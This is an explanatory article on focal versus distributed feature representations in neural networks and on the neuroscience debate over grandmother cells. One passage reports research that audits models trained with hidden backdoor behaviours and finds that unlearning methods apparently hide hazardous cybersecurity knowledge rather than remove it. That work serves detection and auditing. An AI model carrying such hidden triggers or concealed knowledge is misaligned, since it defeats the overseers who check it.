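# Focal and distributed representations: when one hidden dimension carries a feature on its own

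## What it means for a feature to sit on one hidden dimension

An artificial neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers call a property of the input, such as the tense of a verb, focal when it can be read from one number or a handful, and distributed when recovering it takes many numbers together. The distinction affects how people can study networks, and it resembles an older dispute in neuroscience over whether single brain cells represent single things.

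### The vocabulary

For each input, a layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called a hidden vector, hidden because it is neither the network's input nor its output. Each position in the list is a hidden dimension, or unit, and the number at that position is the unit's activation for that input. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space with one axis per unit, which is why much of the discussion uses geometric terms.

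The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as a passage being in French. In other work, a feature is a part of the network itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual units, nodes in a circuit, and entries in the dictionary learned by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a much longer list). If a feature were a unit by definition, it would always need exactly one unit, so focality only makes sense for features that are properties of the input.

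The usual instrument for finding a feature is a linear classifier. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d > t

A probe is a classifier that predicts a feature from a weighted sum of hidden activations. Researchers fit its weights on labeled inputs, then test it on held-out inputs. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the weighted sum measures how far a hidden vector extends in that direction. When only one weight is nonzero, the direction runs along an axis and the probe only thresholds one unit.

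Most recent work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the transformer's computation as a running sum. For each token (a word or part of one) the model keeps a vector *h*, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Part of the addition comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. The rest comes from a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, which works on one token at a time:

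MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here the matrix W₁ maps *h* to a much longer vector, and σ applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W₂ maps the result back to the length of the residual stream, and b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. When people talk about a language model's neurons, they usually mean the entries of the longer vector after σ is applied.

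### Focal and distributed

The term "focal" in this sense comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020), which borrowed it by analogy from a neuroscience study of how the brain sorts speech sounds. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a classifier could recover a grammatical property from a word's vector. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked how many of the vector's dimensions the classifier needs. Let D = {1, …, d} be the full set of dimensions, C a subset of D, and h_C the vector with only the entries in C. The property is focal if a probe can predict it reliably from h_C for some small C. If reliable prediction always requires a large C, the property is dispersed, which is the paper's usual word for distributed.

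"Small" has no fixed value, so focality comes in degrees. The language model BERT, in the version they studied, gives each word a vector of 768 numbers, and two of those numbers are enough to largely separate English present-tense verbs from past-tense ones. That makes tense fairly focal in BERT, though not perfectly so. (They call every dimension of a vector a "neuron", a wider use of the word than the one above.)

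### Four objects in three codes

The definition depends on the choice of axes. Four equally common objects are enough to show how: a red square, a red circle, a green square and a green circle. Code (a) gives each object its own unit. Code (b) has one unit for colour, with red as +1 and green as −1, and one for shape, with square as +1 and circle as −1. Code (c) is code (b) rotated by 45 degrees.

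| Object | Code (a) | Code (b) | Code (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1, +1 | 0, +1.41 |
| Red circle | 0, 1, 0, 0 | +1, −1 | +1.41, 0 |
| Green square | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −1, +1 | −1.41, 0 |
| Green circle | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 |

A blind guess at the colour is right half the time. In code (b), a positive value on the first unit means red, so reading that unit alone gives the colour with 100% accuracy.

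In code (a), reading color from a single unit is at most 75% accurate. The first unit, for example, is on for the red square and off for everything else, so the rule "on means red, off means green" is right for three objects and wrong for the red circle. The sum of the first two units classifies all four objects correctly, since it is 1 for both red objects and 0 for both green ones.

A probe on a single unit of code (c) also reaches only 75%, but for a different reason. The second unit is +1.41 for the red square and −1.41 for the green circle, but 0 for both the red circle and the green square, so no rule based on that unit alone can separate those last two by colour. Similarly, the first unit is 0 for both the red square and the green circle. The sum of the two units is +1.41 for every red object and −1.41 for every green one, so a probe that uses both units is always right.

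The rotation loses no information. The sum of the two units divided by 1.41 gives back the colour value of code (b), and the second unit minus the first, divided by 1.41, gives back the shape value. The distances between objects are also unchanged, so the red square and the red circle lie 2 apart in both codes. A probe that reads all the units at once therefore does equally well on either code, and the difference is visible only to someone who reads one unit at a time.

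A feature is focal or distributed relative to a set of axes, so the same code can be focal for one feature and distributed for another. Consider whether the object is a red square. In code (a), the first unit is enough to identify the red square, and so is the second unit in code (c), which exceeds 1 only for that object. In code (b), identifying it requires both units. Code (b) therefore can't be called focal, or the other two distributed, without specifying the feature.

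Code (a) also shows how little a successful probe may prove. In *Distributed Representations*, an informal note for the AI company Anthropic, Olah (2023) points out that a linear probe will find "red" in a code of this type. Yet the code has units only for particular coloured shapes, and Olah sees no good reason to say it has a "red" feature. A weighted sum of the units recovers the colour, but nothing in the code groups red things together.

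### Three meanings of "distributed"

"Distributed" is a much older term than "focal" in this field, and it covers largely unrelated arrangements. The classic definition comes from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). A local representation uses one computing element for each entity, whereas a distributed one represents each entity as a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities.

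That definition is about whole entities, which is a source of confusion. By its standard, code (a) is local and code (b) is distributed, because code (b) uses two units for the red square and the same colour unit for all four objects. But colour in code (b) is completely focal. Hinton and colleagues describe each active unit as standing for a "microfeature" of the item, so a network can have a distributed representation of objects while representing each of their properties focally. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, use "distributed" in much the same way, for codes in which several elements can vary independently, and contrast it with one-hot codes such as (a), in which exactly one unit is on. They are interested in how many cases a code can distinguish, which is N for a one-hot code with N on-off units and up to 2^N when the units vary independently.

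Olah calls this arrangement composition and illustrates it with coloured shapes that the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe devised in 1989. Thorpe's "local" code has a unit for every combination of colour and shape. His "semi-local" code has one unit for each colour and one for each shape, and two units are on at a time. Code (b) compresses the semi-local code by using one signed unit in place of two opposite ones.

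A second meaning of "distributed", and the one that contrasts with "focal", is that a feature lies off the axes, as colour does in code (c). Olah dismisses this meaning as trivial because a rotation does not change the geometry. That is right if a later step uses the whole vector linearly, but not if the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Applying ReLU to code (b) turns the four objects into (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are all still distinct. Applying it to code (c) turns both green objects into (0, 0), so their shapes can no longer be recovered. An operation like this gives the axes a special status, which makes them a privileged basis. Barez and colleagues explain that the neurons inside an MLP block have a privileged basis for this reason, whereas no such operation singles out the axes of the residual stream.

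*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the units of the residual stream are arbitrary, with features lying at any angle to them, in 12 language models. For each of several linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, the researchers found the single unit that correlated best with it and measured the correlation on fresh examples. Then they rotated the axes at random and repeated the search. The original axes did better on all five groups of features, with correlations 0.018 to 0.054 higher on average. But a rotation optimised for the purpose did far better than the original axes in every model. The units of these models are therefore a slightly better place to look for a feature than a random set of directions, but much worse than the best set. In real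 networks, features can be more or less off the axes, and Olah's "trivial" case is common.

The remaining meaning is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, two units can store the four objects as unrelated items if each object is assigned an arbitrary on-off pattern: red square 00, red circle 11, green square 01, green circle 10. A linear probe can't then read colour, even from both units together, because no weighted sum puts 00 and 11 on one side of a threshold and 01 and 10 on the other. Thorpe's "highly distributed" code works on this principle, with four units for all his coloured shapes. His "semi-distributed" code is a mixture, in which two units together represent green and another two together represent square, while each unit also helps to encode something else.

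Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same capacity. Four on-off units have 16 joint states. A network can use them to represent four yes-or-no properties that combine freely, or 16 unrelated items that never occur together, but it cannot do both in full. A compromise depends on features being rare. If most are absent most of the time, many combinations never occur, and the network can use those states to represent other things. A space with *d* axes can give at most *d* features an axis each, so superposition forces some features off the axes. Features can also lie off the axes without superposition, as in code (c), which has two features and two units.

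### Whether a unit suffices, and what else it responds to

"Focal" describes a feature, while "monosemantic" describes a unit. Gurnee and colleagues define a monosemantic unit as one that activates for exactly one feature; a polysemantic unit activates for several unrelated ones. A feature can be focal on a polysemantic unit, and a monosemantic unit can activate for a feature that isn't focal. People often confuse the two terms and assume that finding a feature on one unit shows that the unit activates only for that feature.

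A feature can be focal on a unit that is not monosemantic, as ASCII text shows. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) offers the eight-bit ASCII code for a letter as an everyday example of a distributed encoding. The code spreads the letter's identity across several bits, but a single bit carries its case. Capital A is 01000001 and small a is 01100001, and the third bit from the left makes the same difference for every letter of the English alphabet. That bit is also 1 in the code for every digit and for the space, which have no case, so it reliably indicates case only among letters.

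The same mistake is possible with language models. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trained and tested each probe only on words that have the property in question, so a probe for tense was never applied to words without tense. Tense would count as focal if one dimension separated past from present among verbs, whatever values that dimension took on prepositions.

A unit can be monosemantic without making a broader feature focal, as with a neuron that fires on French nouns and nothing else. Gurnee and colleagues use this case to explain two standard measures. Precision is the share of a unit's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases on which it fires. As a detector of French, the noun neuron has perfect precision, since everything it fires on is French, but poor recall, since it does not fire on French verbs. In such a network, "is a French noun" is focal, but "is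 French" is not unless some other unit carries it. Similarly, the first unit of code (a) detects "red" with a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. As a detector of small letters, the ASCII bit has perfect recall but low precision, because it fires on all of them and on many other characters. Low precision with high recall may mean that a unit is polysemantic, or that it tracks something broader than the feature the researcher had in mind.

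How many things a unit responds to also depends on what counts as one thing. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, illustrates this with McClelland and Rumelhart's 1981 model of reading, which has units for letters and units for words. The unit for the letter T responds to every word with a T in it. Someone who tested it only with whole words would find that it responds to dozens of unrelated items, although it stands for one letter.

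Showing that a unit is monosemantic therefore takes more evidence than showing that a feature is focal. A researcher can show that a feature is focal with labels for that feature and a unit that predicts them, but establishing monosemanticity requires ruling out everything else the unit might respond to, in any text the model could be given. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that looked dedicated to a single feature, such as whether a text is Python code, but judged that no available method could prove monosemanticity conclusively.

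## Why a feature on one unit is easier to use

People who study a network want to read its features, find them from limited data, and change them to see what happens. A focal feature makes all three easier, though the benefit for reading is smaller than one might expect.

### Reading the feature

To read a feature from one unit, a researcher needs to know the unit, the threshold, and which side of the threshold means "yes". A feature that lies along a general direction needs a weight for every unit, or 768 weights in BERT. This difference mostly disappears once the researcher has the weights, because a linear reader can then use the direction as well as it can use an axis, as the rotated code (c) showed. The network's next layer can do the same, because each neuron in an MLP block starts from a weighted sum of the whole residual stream.

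Some features involve two units but still need only a weighted sum. In code (b), the colour and shape units add up to 2 for the red square and to 0 or −2 for everything else, so a threshold of 1 picks out the red square. Other features depend on the units jointly in a way no weighted sum can capture. The smallest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), where two units are each on (1) or off (0) and the feature is present when exactly one of them is on.

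| h₁ | h₂ | Feature | h₁ + h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 2 × ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | absent | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | present | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | present | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | absent | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the four cases are equally common. Whether the first unit is on or off, the feature is present half the time, so any rule based on that unit alone is right 50% of the time. The same goes for the second unit. A linear classifier on both units can reach 75%. The rule "present if h₁ + h₂ > 0.5", for instance, fails only when both units are on. To get all four cases right, the weights and the threshold would have to satisfy

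w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  0 ≤ t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition.

A nonlinear classifier reaches 100% accuracy with just one extra ReLU unit, which is on only when both inputs are on (last column of the table). A network can compute this XOR in a single MLP block. If it writes the result to one unit, the feature is focal in the next layer, even though no linear probe could read it in the layer before. Colour in the superposed code for coloured shapes was an XOR of this kind.

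XOR extends to any number of units. If each unit is either +1 or −1, the product of a chosen set of units shows whether an even or an odd number of them are negative. This product is called a parity. When the units vary independently and are positive half the time, knowing all but one of the units in the set gives no information about their parity. Reing and colleagues point out that any subset of a layer's units might jointly encode something, and a layer of *n* units has 2^n subsets. A layer of 768 units has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. Their method, Activation Spectroscopy, relies on a theorem that every function of *n* such two-valued units is a unique weighted sum of parities. It estimates the combined squared weight of a family of subsets and drops the family if the total is small. This makes the search feasible when a few parities have most of the squared weight, but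 it is much more complicated than checking 768 units one by one.

### Finding it from few examples

When a weighted sum is enough, finding the weights usually takes labeled examples, and a focal feature can need fewer of them. Suppose a layer has *n* on-off units, one of which carries the feature while the rest switch on and off at random. An irrelevant unit matches all of *m* labels with probability 1/2^m, so on average about n/2^m irrelevant units will match them all. That average is less than 0.001 for 768 units and 20 labeled examples, or for a million units and 30 examples. Someone who instead fits a separate weight to each of the 768 units learns very little from a perfect fit on 20 examples, because some combination of that many weights will usually fit any labels.

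Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved general results on both sides of this comparison. The paper mainly studied logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, with two penalties on large weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. L1 tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so it favours classifiers that use few dimensions.

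For L1, Ng proved that a modest number of examples is enough. Suppose some good classifier uses only *r* of the *n* dimensions, with no weight larger than *K* in size. Ng's procedure fits the training data under a series of caps on the sum of absolute weights (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to a maximum *C* of at least *rK*) and keeps the version that does best on held-out examples. To come within ε of the good classifier's expected loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs no more than the order of

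log n × (a polynomial in r, K, C, 1/ε and log(1/δ))

examples. If everything else stays fixed, going from a thousand dimensions to a million doubles the logarithm, and so only doubles the number of examples in the bound. The theorem assumes that inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. It also promises only to nearly match the good sparse classifier, which is worth little if no sparse classifier does well. And it promises accuracy, not the identity of the unit. If two units carry the same information, the procedure may settle on either.

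The other result concerns rotation-invariant learners, whose predictions do not change when all the training inputs and the test input are rotated in the same way. Logistic regression with the L2 penalty is an example, because rotation preserves sums of squares. The weight vector (1, 0) reads colour from code (b), and its counterpart for code (c) is (0.71, 0.71). The squares add up to 1 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 1 in the first and 1.41 in the second. L2 therefore penalises the two equally, while L1 penalises the second more. Ng's list of rotation-invariant learners also includes unregularised logistic regression, the perceptron, most support vector machines, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from suitably symmetric random starting weights, but it does not include decision trees that split on one dimension at a time.

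Ng proved that for any rotation-invariant learner, there is a problem with *n* input dimensions in which the label depends only on whether the first dimension exceeds a threshold, yet the learner needs at least on the order of *n*/ε examples to bring its error rate down to ε. The proof requires ε below 1/8 and a chance of failure below 1/100. A good method for selecting dimensions would need only on the order of log *n* examples.

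The theorem describes a worst case, and many real problems are easier. Support vector machines, for example, often do well in spaces with a huge number of dimensions. Ng reconciles this with the theorem by arguing that their performance depends on the gap between the two classes relative to the diameter of the data. Irrelevant dimensions increase the diameter without changing the gap. An L2 probe may therefore do much better than the bound suggests on a layer whose irrelevant units barely vary.

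Ng's experiments, though, showed a large difference between L1 and L2. The inputs were random vectors with up to 1,000 dimensions, only one of which affected the label, and each classifier had 100 examples, 30 of them set aside for choosing the strength of the penalty. As the number of dimensions grew to 1,000, the error stayed low with L1 but climbed quickly with L2 towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also had clearly lower error when three dimensions were relevant, and when every dimension had some influence but each had half as much as the one before.

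Ng's results concern the inputs to a classifier, which for a probe are hidden activations. They imply that a focal feature reduces the number of labels needed only if the probe is trained with a preference for few dimensions. An L2 probe does exactly as well on code (c) as on code (b), so it gains nothing from having colour on an axis. An L1 probe needs far fewer labels when the feature is focal, but Ng's bound doesn't guarantee the same reduction when the feature is spread evenly over the layer, because *r* is then as large as *n*.

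### Inspecting and changing a unit

A model also has a finite number of units. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 12,288 MLP neurons each, or 442,368 in total, and a researcher can document all of them before knowing which feature will matter. Nobody can document every direction, so researchers first have to train something, such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder, to select a few.

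The simplest way to document a unit is to run a large body of text through the model and list the passages that activate the unit most. Newer methods add experiments. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. New text written from the descriptions also made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This second result is harder to get by accident than the first. Telling activating passages from random text is fairly easy, because most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron, so even a description that is too broad could be enough.

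The search can also start from a concept. *ExpertLens* (2026) took concepts such as "cat", used a technique from work on steering language models to identify the neurons responsible for each, and then inspected those neurons. The resulting representations were stable across models and datasets, and closely resembled human representations inferred from behaviour.

Changing a neuron is just as direct. In an MLP block, neuron *i* adds its activation aᵢ times a fixed vector, column *i* of the matrix W₂, to the residual stream. Clamping the neuron means holding its activation at a chosen value *c*, which changes the block's output by

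(c − aᵢ) × (column i of W₂)

and leaves the other neurons in the block as they were. With *c* at zero this is an ablation. With a high *c* it is a form of steering, in which a researcher pushes the model's behaviour in some direction by altering its activations. To do the same with a distributed feature, the researcher has to know the direction and shift many units together.

Adding or subtracting a single neuron's output vector can change what a model says it is. *Neuron Persona Library*, an online collection, tests this for every MLP neuron in Qwen3-8B by adding the neuron's output vector to the residual stream or subtracting it, then asking the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. For example, adding the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 made it say that it was a smallpox virus.

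The first push was 1.25 times as long as a typical residual-stream vector, probably far more than the neuron ever adds by itself, and the creators reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the model processed the same question in a different batch. The clear cases were more stable. When the creators retried 580 distinct personas in three batch layouts, 536 reappeared. A language model sorted the replies into categories, and no human checked its labels. The collection is better evidence that single neurons offer many ways to steer a model than that each neuron has the role its persona suggests.

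A more practical test is whether neurons can work as well as the tools people already use for detection and steering, most of which need training on labeled examples or a large sample of activations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons from open-weight models with no further training. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automatically written descriptions of them, and what their output vectors contribute to the model's answer.

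The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or a search for similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. The detection result is expected, because a trained classifier can put all its weight on the best neuron or combine it with others, so with enough labels it should rarely do worse. Using a neuron without training a classifier is most attractive when nobody has collected labels yet.

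Clamping a neuron affects everything it contributes to, so pushing one feature might also change another. In the companion article *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, however, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Because each neuron has a fixed place in the network, researchers can also compare a model neuron by neuron before and after further training. Shone and Dunlap did this with models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The comparison helped an auditor discover these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models after "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide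 the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how the methods hid it.

### Older doubts about single units

Two studies of image classifiers gave researchers reasons to be wary of single units. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks that rely heavily on single units do worse on new inputs. They trained some networks on images with true labels and others on images with partly shuffled labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. Then they set more and more units to zero, in random order. The networks that had memorised lost accuracy faster than those trained on true labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on correctly labelled images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection, the five that generalised best lost accuracy more slowly than the five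 that generalised worst.

Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs a network in random directions rather than along its axes. The memorising networks' performance again fell more, so their brittleness was not specific to single units and is not clear evidence against focal features. The researchers suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a disturbance in any direction is more likely to damage something.

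They also measured each unit's class selectivity, or how strongly it prefers one of the categories that the network has to tell apart:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average over all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The index predicted a unit's importance poorly. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had a correlation of 0.095 with the damage done by removing the unit. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage.

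Class selectivity, however, is a much narrower measure than focality. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals and four are vehicles. A unit that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle makes "is an animal" perfectly focal, but its class selectivity is only 0.29, because for any one animal class, five of the nine other classes activate the unit just as strongly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes.

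Later ablation studies gave mixed results. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues found that removing a class-selective unit hurts accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the unit's own class, and that gains on other classes can cancel the loss. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation can't show whether a network needed a selective unit in the first place, because it removes the unit from a network that has already learned to work with it. And if several units carry the same information, removing one may do no visible harm even though the information is essential.

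So they intervened during training instead, by adding the average selectivity of the units to the quantity that training optimises, with a sign that either encouraged or discouraged selectivity. Discouraging selectivity raised the test accuracy of a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by around 2%. Encouraging selectivity even slightly lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

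These results make it hard to maintain that an image classifier needs class-selective hidden units. They are weaker evidence on whether a feature is better on an axis or off it. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the selectivity had only moved from single units to other directions, and found that it had fallen along those directions too, so the experiment did not compare the same feature on and off an axis. Forcing hidden units to respond to the network's final categories may also interfere with simpler features, such as edges and textures, that those categories depend on.

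Tigges and colleagues recount that much of the field then moved away from neurons for a different reason. Single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and learned features looked cleaner. The November 2026 work reopens the question for language models, but it doesn't contradict the two older studies, because it doesn't test whether a network would generalise better with less selective units. Shone and Dunlap's method for building a detector needs only a trained model that contains a suitable neuron, even if the model could have worked without that neuron.

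## Grandmother cells and the dispute over localist coding

Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about whether single nerve cells stand for single things. A scheme in which they do is called localist coding. Its best-known example is the grandmother cell, a neuron that would respond only to one's grandmother. Many of the arguments about single units in artificial networks first came up in this dispute.

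### From a joke to a theory

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969, which *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a person's mother, whether she appears in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. He destroys all of these neurons in Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy then remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday, but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is in general, but has lost the idea of his own. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

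Later versions of the idea often omit two details of this story. Lettvin's surgeon finds thousands of mother cells, so the idea never required one cell per person. Portnoy also loses the concept of his mother when he loses these cells, so they are necessary for it.

Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had already proposed much the same thing in earnest in a 1967 book, where he called the cells gnostic neurons. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells at successive stages of the visual system respond to increasingly specific patterns, and Konorski supposed that the progression continues up to faces, hands and places. Because he also knew of patients who could no longer recognise faces after brain damage, he predicted that gnostic neurons for similar things lie close together, so that an injury can remove a whole category.

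A few years later Gross's laboratory found neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that responded selectively to hands or faces. For some time these were the best evidence for grandmother cells. But Gross judged that most of them do not strictly qualify as grandmother cells, because even the most selective face cells usually also respond to a variety of other faces, though more weakly.

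Horace Barlow took a middle position in a 1972 article that proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. As Gross recounts, Barlow thought that representing every aspect of a percept would take a small number of cells rather than one. He called them cardinal cells, after William James's "pontifical" cell, a single cell to which all of consciousness would attach, because there are more cardinals than popes. In Barlow's scheme, few neurons at the upper levels are active at any moment, and each carries a lot of information. He seems to have become more favorable to grandmother cells later. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, quotes him as claiming that they exist and can now be "recorded from and studied reliably."

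### What each kind of code is good for

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's 1986 chapter, the source of the standard definition of a distributed representation, made the opposing case. One of its main arguments was that distributed representations generalise automatically. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. If the two animals have overlapping patterns of activity, changing the connections from the chimpanzee pattern also changes what the gorilla pattern produces. If each animal has a single unit with its own connections, learning the fact about chimpanzees does not change what the gorilla unit produces.

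Mike Page replied in *Connectionist modeling in psychology: a localist manifesto* (2000) that localist models can generalise too. They need a unit for each item at only one level, and the levels below can be distributed. An item's unit responds partially to similar inputs, so a gorilla would weakly activate the chimpanzee unit and whatever that unit is connected to. Spare copies of each unit protect the model against damage.

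In *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, Bowers (2009) challenged parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of network modelling that grew out of the 1986 work, and argued that recordings from single neurons fit localist models. Zimmer (2009), in *Discover* magazine, described this as a call to take Lettvin's fictional surgeon seriously.

Bowers and other localists also point to the superposition catastrophe, a problem that the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg named in the 1980s. When a network holds two items at once, their patterns of activity add up, and it may be impossible to tell from the sum which items produced it. The coloured shapes from earlier illustrate this. Code (a) has one unit per object, while code (b) has one unit for colour and one for shape.

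| Objects held at once | Sum in code (a) | Sum in code (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and green circle | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Red circle and green square | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In code (b) the two pairs give the same sum, so no later step can tell them apart, whereas in code (a) each pair has its own sum. This problem differs from superposition in the sense of storing more features than there are dimensions, because code (b) fails with only two features and two units.

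The catastrophe is a strong argument against compact codes in which every unit takes part in every item, but a much weaker one against distributed codes that use few units at a time. Suppose a layer has 1,000 on-off units and each item switches on a random 10 of them. Two items together switch on at most 20 units. The chance that all 10 units of a given third item are among those 20 is less than one in a billion billion, so a reader can tell which items are present even though no unit belongs to just one of them. Similar items with overlapping patterns would be easier to confuse, so short-term memory for several similar words is a better case for localist units than memory in general.

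### The "Jennifer Aniston" cells

The recordings that revived the debate came from people with epilepsy. Surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to find where seizures began, and fine wires at the electrode tips could record single cells. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight such patients in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

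In a morning session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made at least one unit respond. Later they showed three to eight views of each of those people or things, for an average of 89 pictures per session. They presented every picture six times, for one second each. To count as a response, a unit's firing had to exceed its baseline average by five standard deviations and include at least two spikes.

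Over 21 of these later sessions, they recorded 993 units: 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", in which the spikes of several nearby cells could not be separated. Only 132 units, about 13%, responded to any picture, and on average those responded to 2.8% of the pictures they were tested on. Fifty-one of the 132 responded to different views of the same thing: 38 to a person, six to a landmark, five to an animal and two to an object.

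One neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included Aniston with Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, to Berry dressed as Catwoman and to her written name. Nothing about the shapes or colours of these images explains what they share. (Researchers later found units with a similar range in CLIP, an artificial network trained on captioned images.)

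Quian Quiroga and colleagues scored these neurons by the area under an ROC curve, which measures how well a threshold on one unit's firing separates the target pictures from the rest. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The Aniston neuron scored 1.00, and the median for the 51 units was 0.94. This is the same test as a probe on a single hidden dimension. The Aniston neuron's score shows that "is Jennifer Aniston" was close to perfectly focal among the pictures shown, but not that the neuron was monosemantic, since the patient saw only 87 pictures.

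The researchers themselves rejected the idea of one neuron per percept. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. The sessions also covered only a tiny part of what a person can recognise, so if only one picture could make a neuron fire, the researchers would have been extremely unlikely to find it so quickly.

### How many things, and how many cells

If a person can recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responds to exactly one of them, the chance that a given neuron's one thing is among the 94 screening pictures is about 1 in 200. With 47 units recorded per session, researchers would then find a responsive unit in about one session out of five. They found more than six per session. Choosing the later pictures to suit the units cannot explain this, because a unit must respond to something before anyone can choose pictures for it. The gap would shrink, however, if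 the brain has many more neurons for celebrities and relatives than for other things.

Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, by the cells' discoverers, applies similar reasoning to the number of neurons per concept. If only one of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobes responded to Aniston, a session with 47 units would have about a 1 in 20 million chance of including it. Finding one at all strongly suggests that many more neurons respond to her.

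Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned this into an estimate. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. If there are *U* things to represent, a strict grandmother cell has *a* = 1/*U*, while in a fully distributed code *a* is 1/2. They began by treating every value of *a* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a neuron that responds to *s* of *S* pictures, Bayes' rule then gives the probability density

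p(a | s) = (S + 1) × (S choose s) × aˢ × (1 − a)^(S − s)

where "S choose s" is the number of ways to pick *s* pictures out of *S*. If a neuron responds to one picture in 100, the curve peaks at 1%, but values from about 0.2% to 5% remain plausible. One neuron therefore says little. Waydo and colleagues extended the method to all the neurons recorded together in a session, including those that never responded, and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

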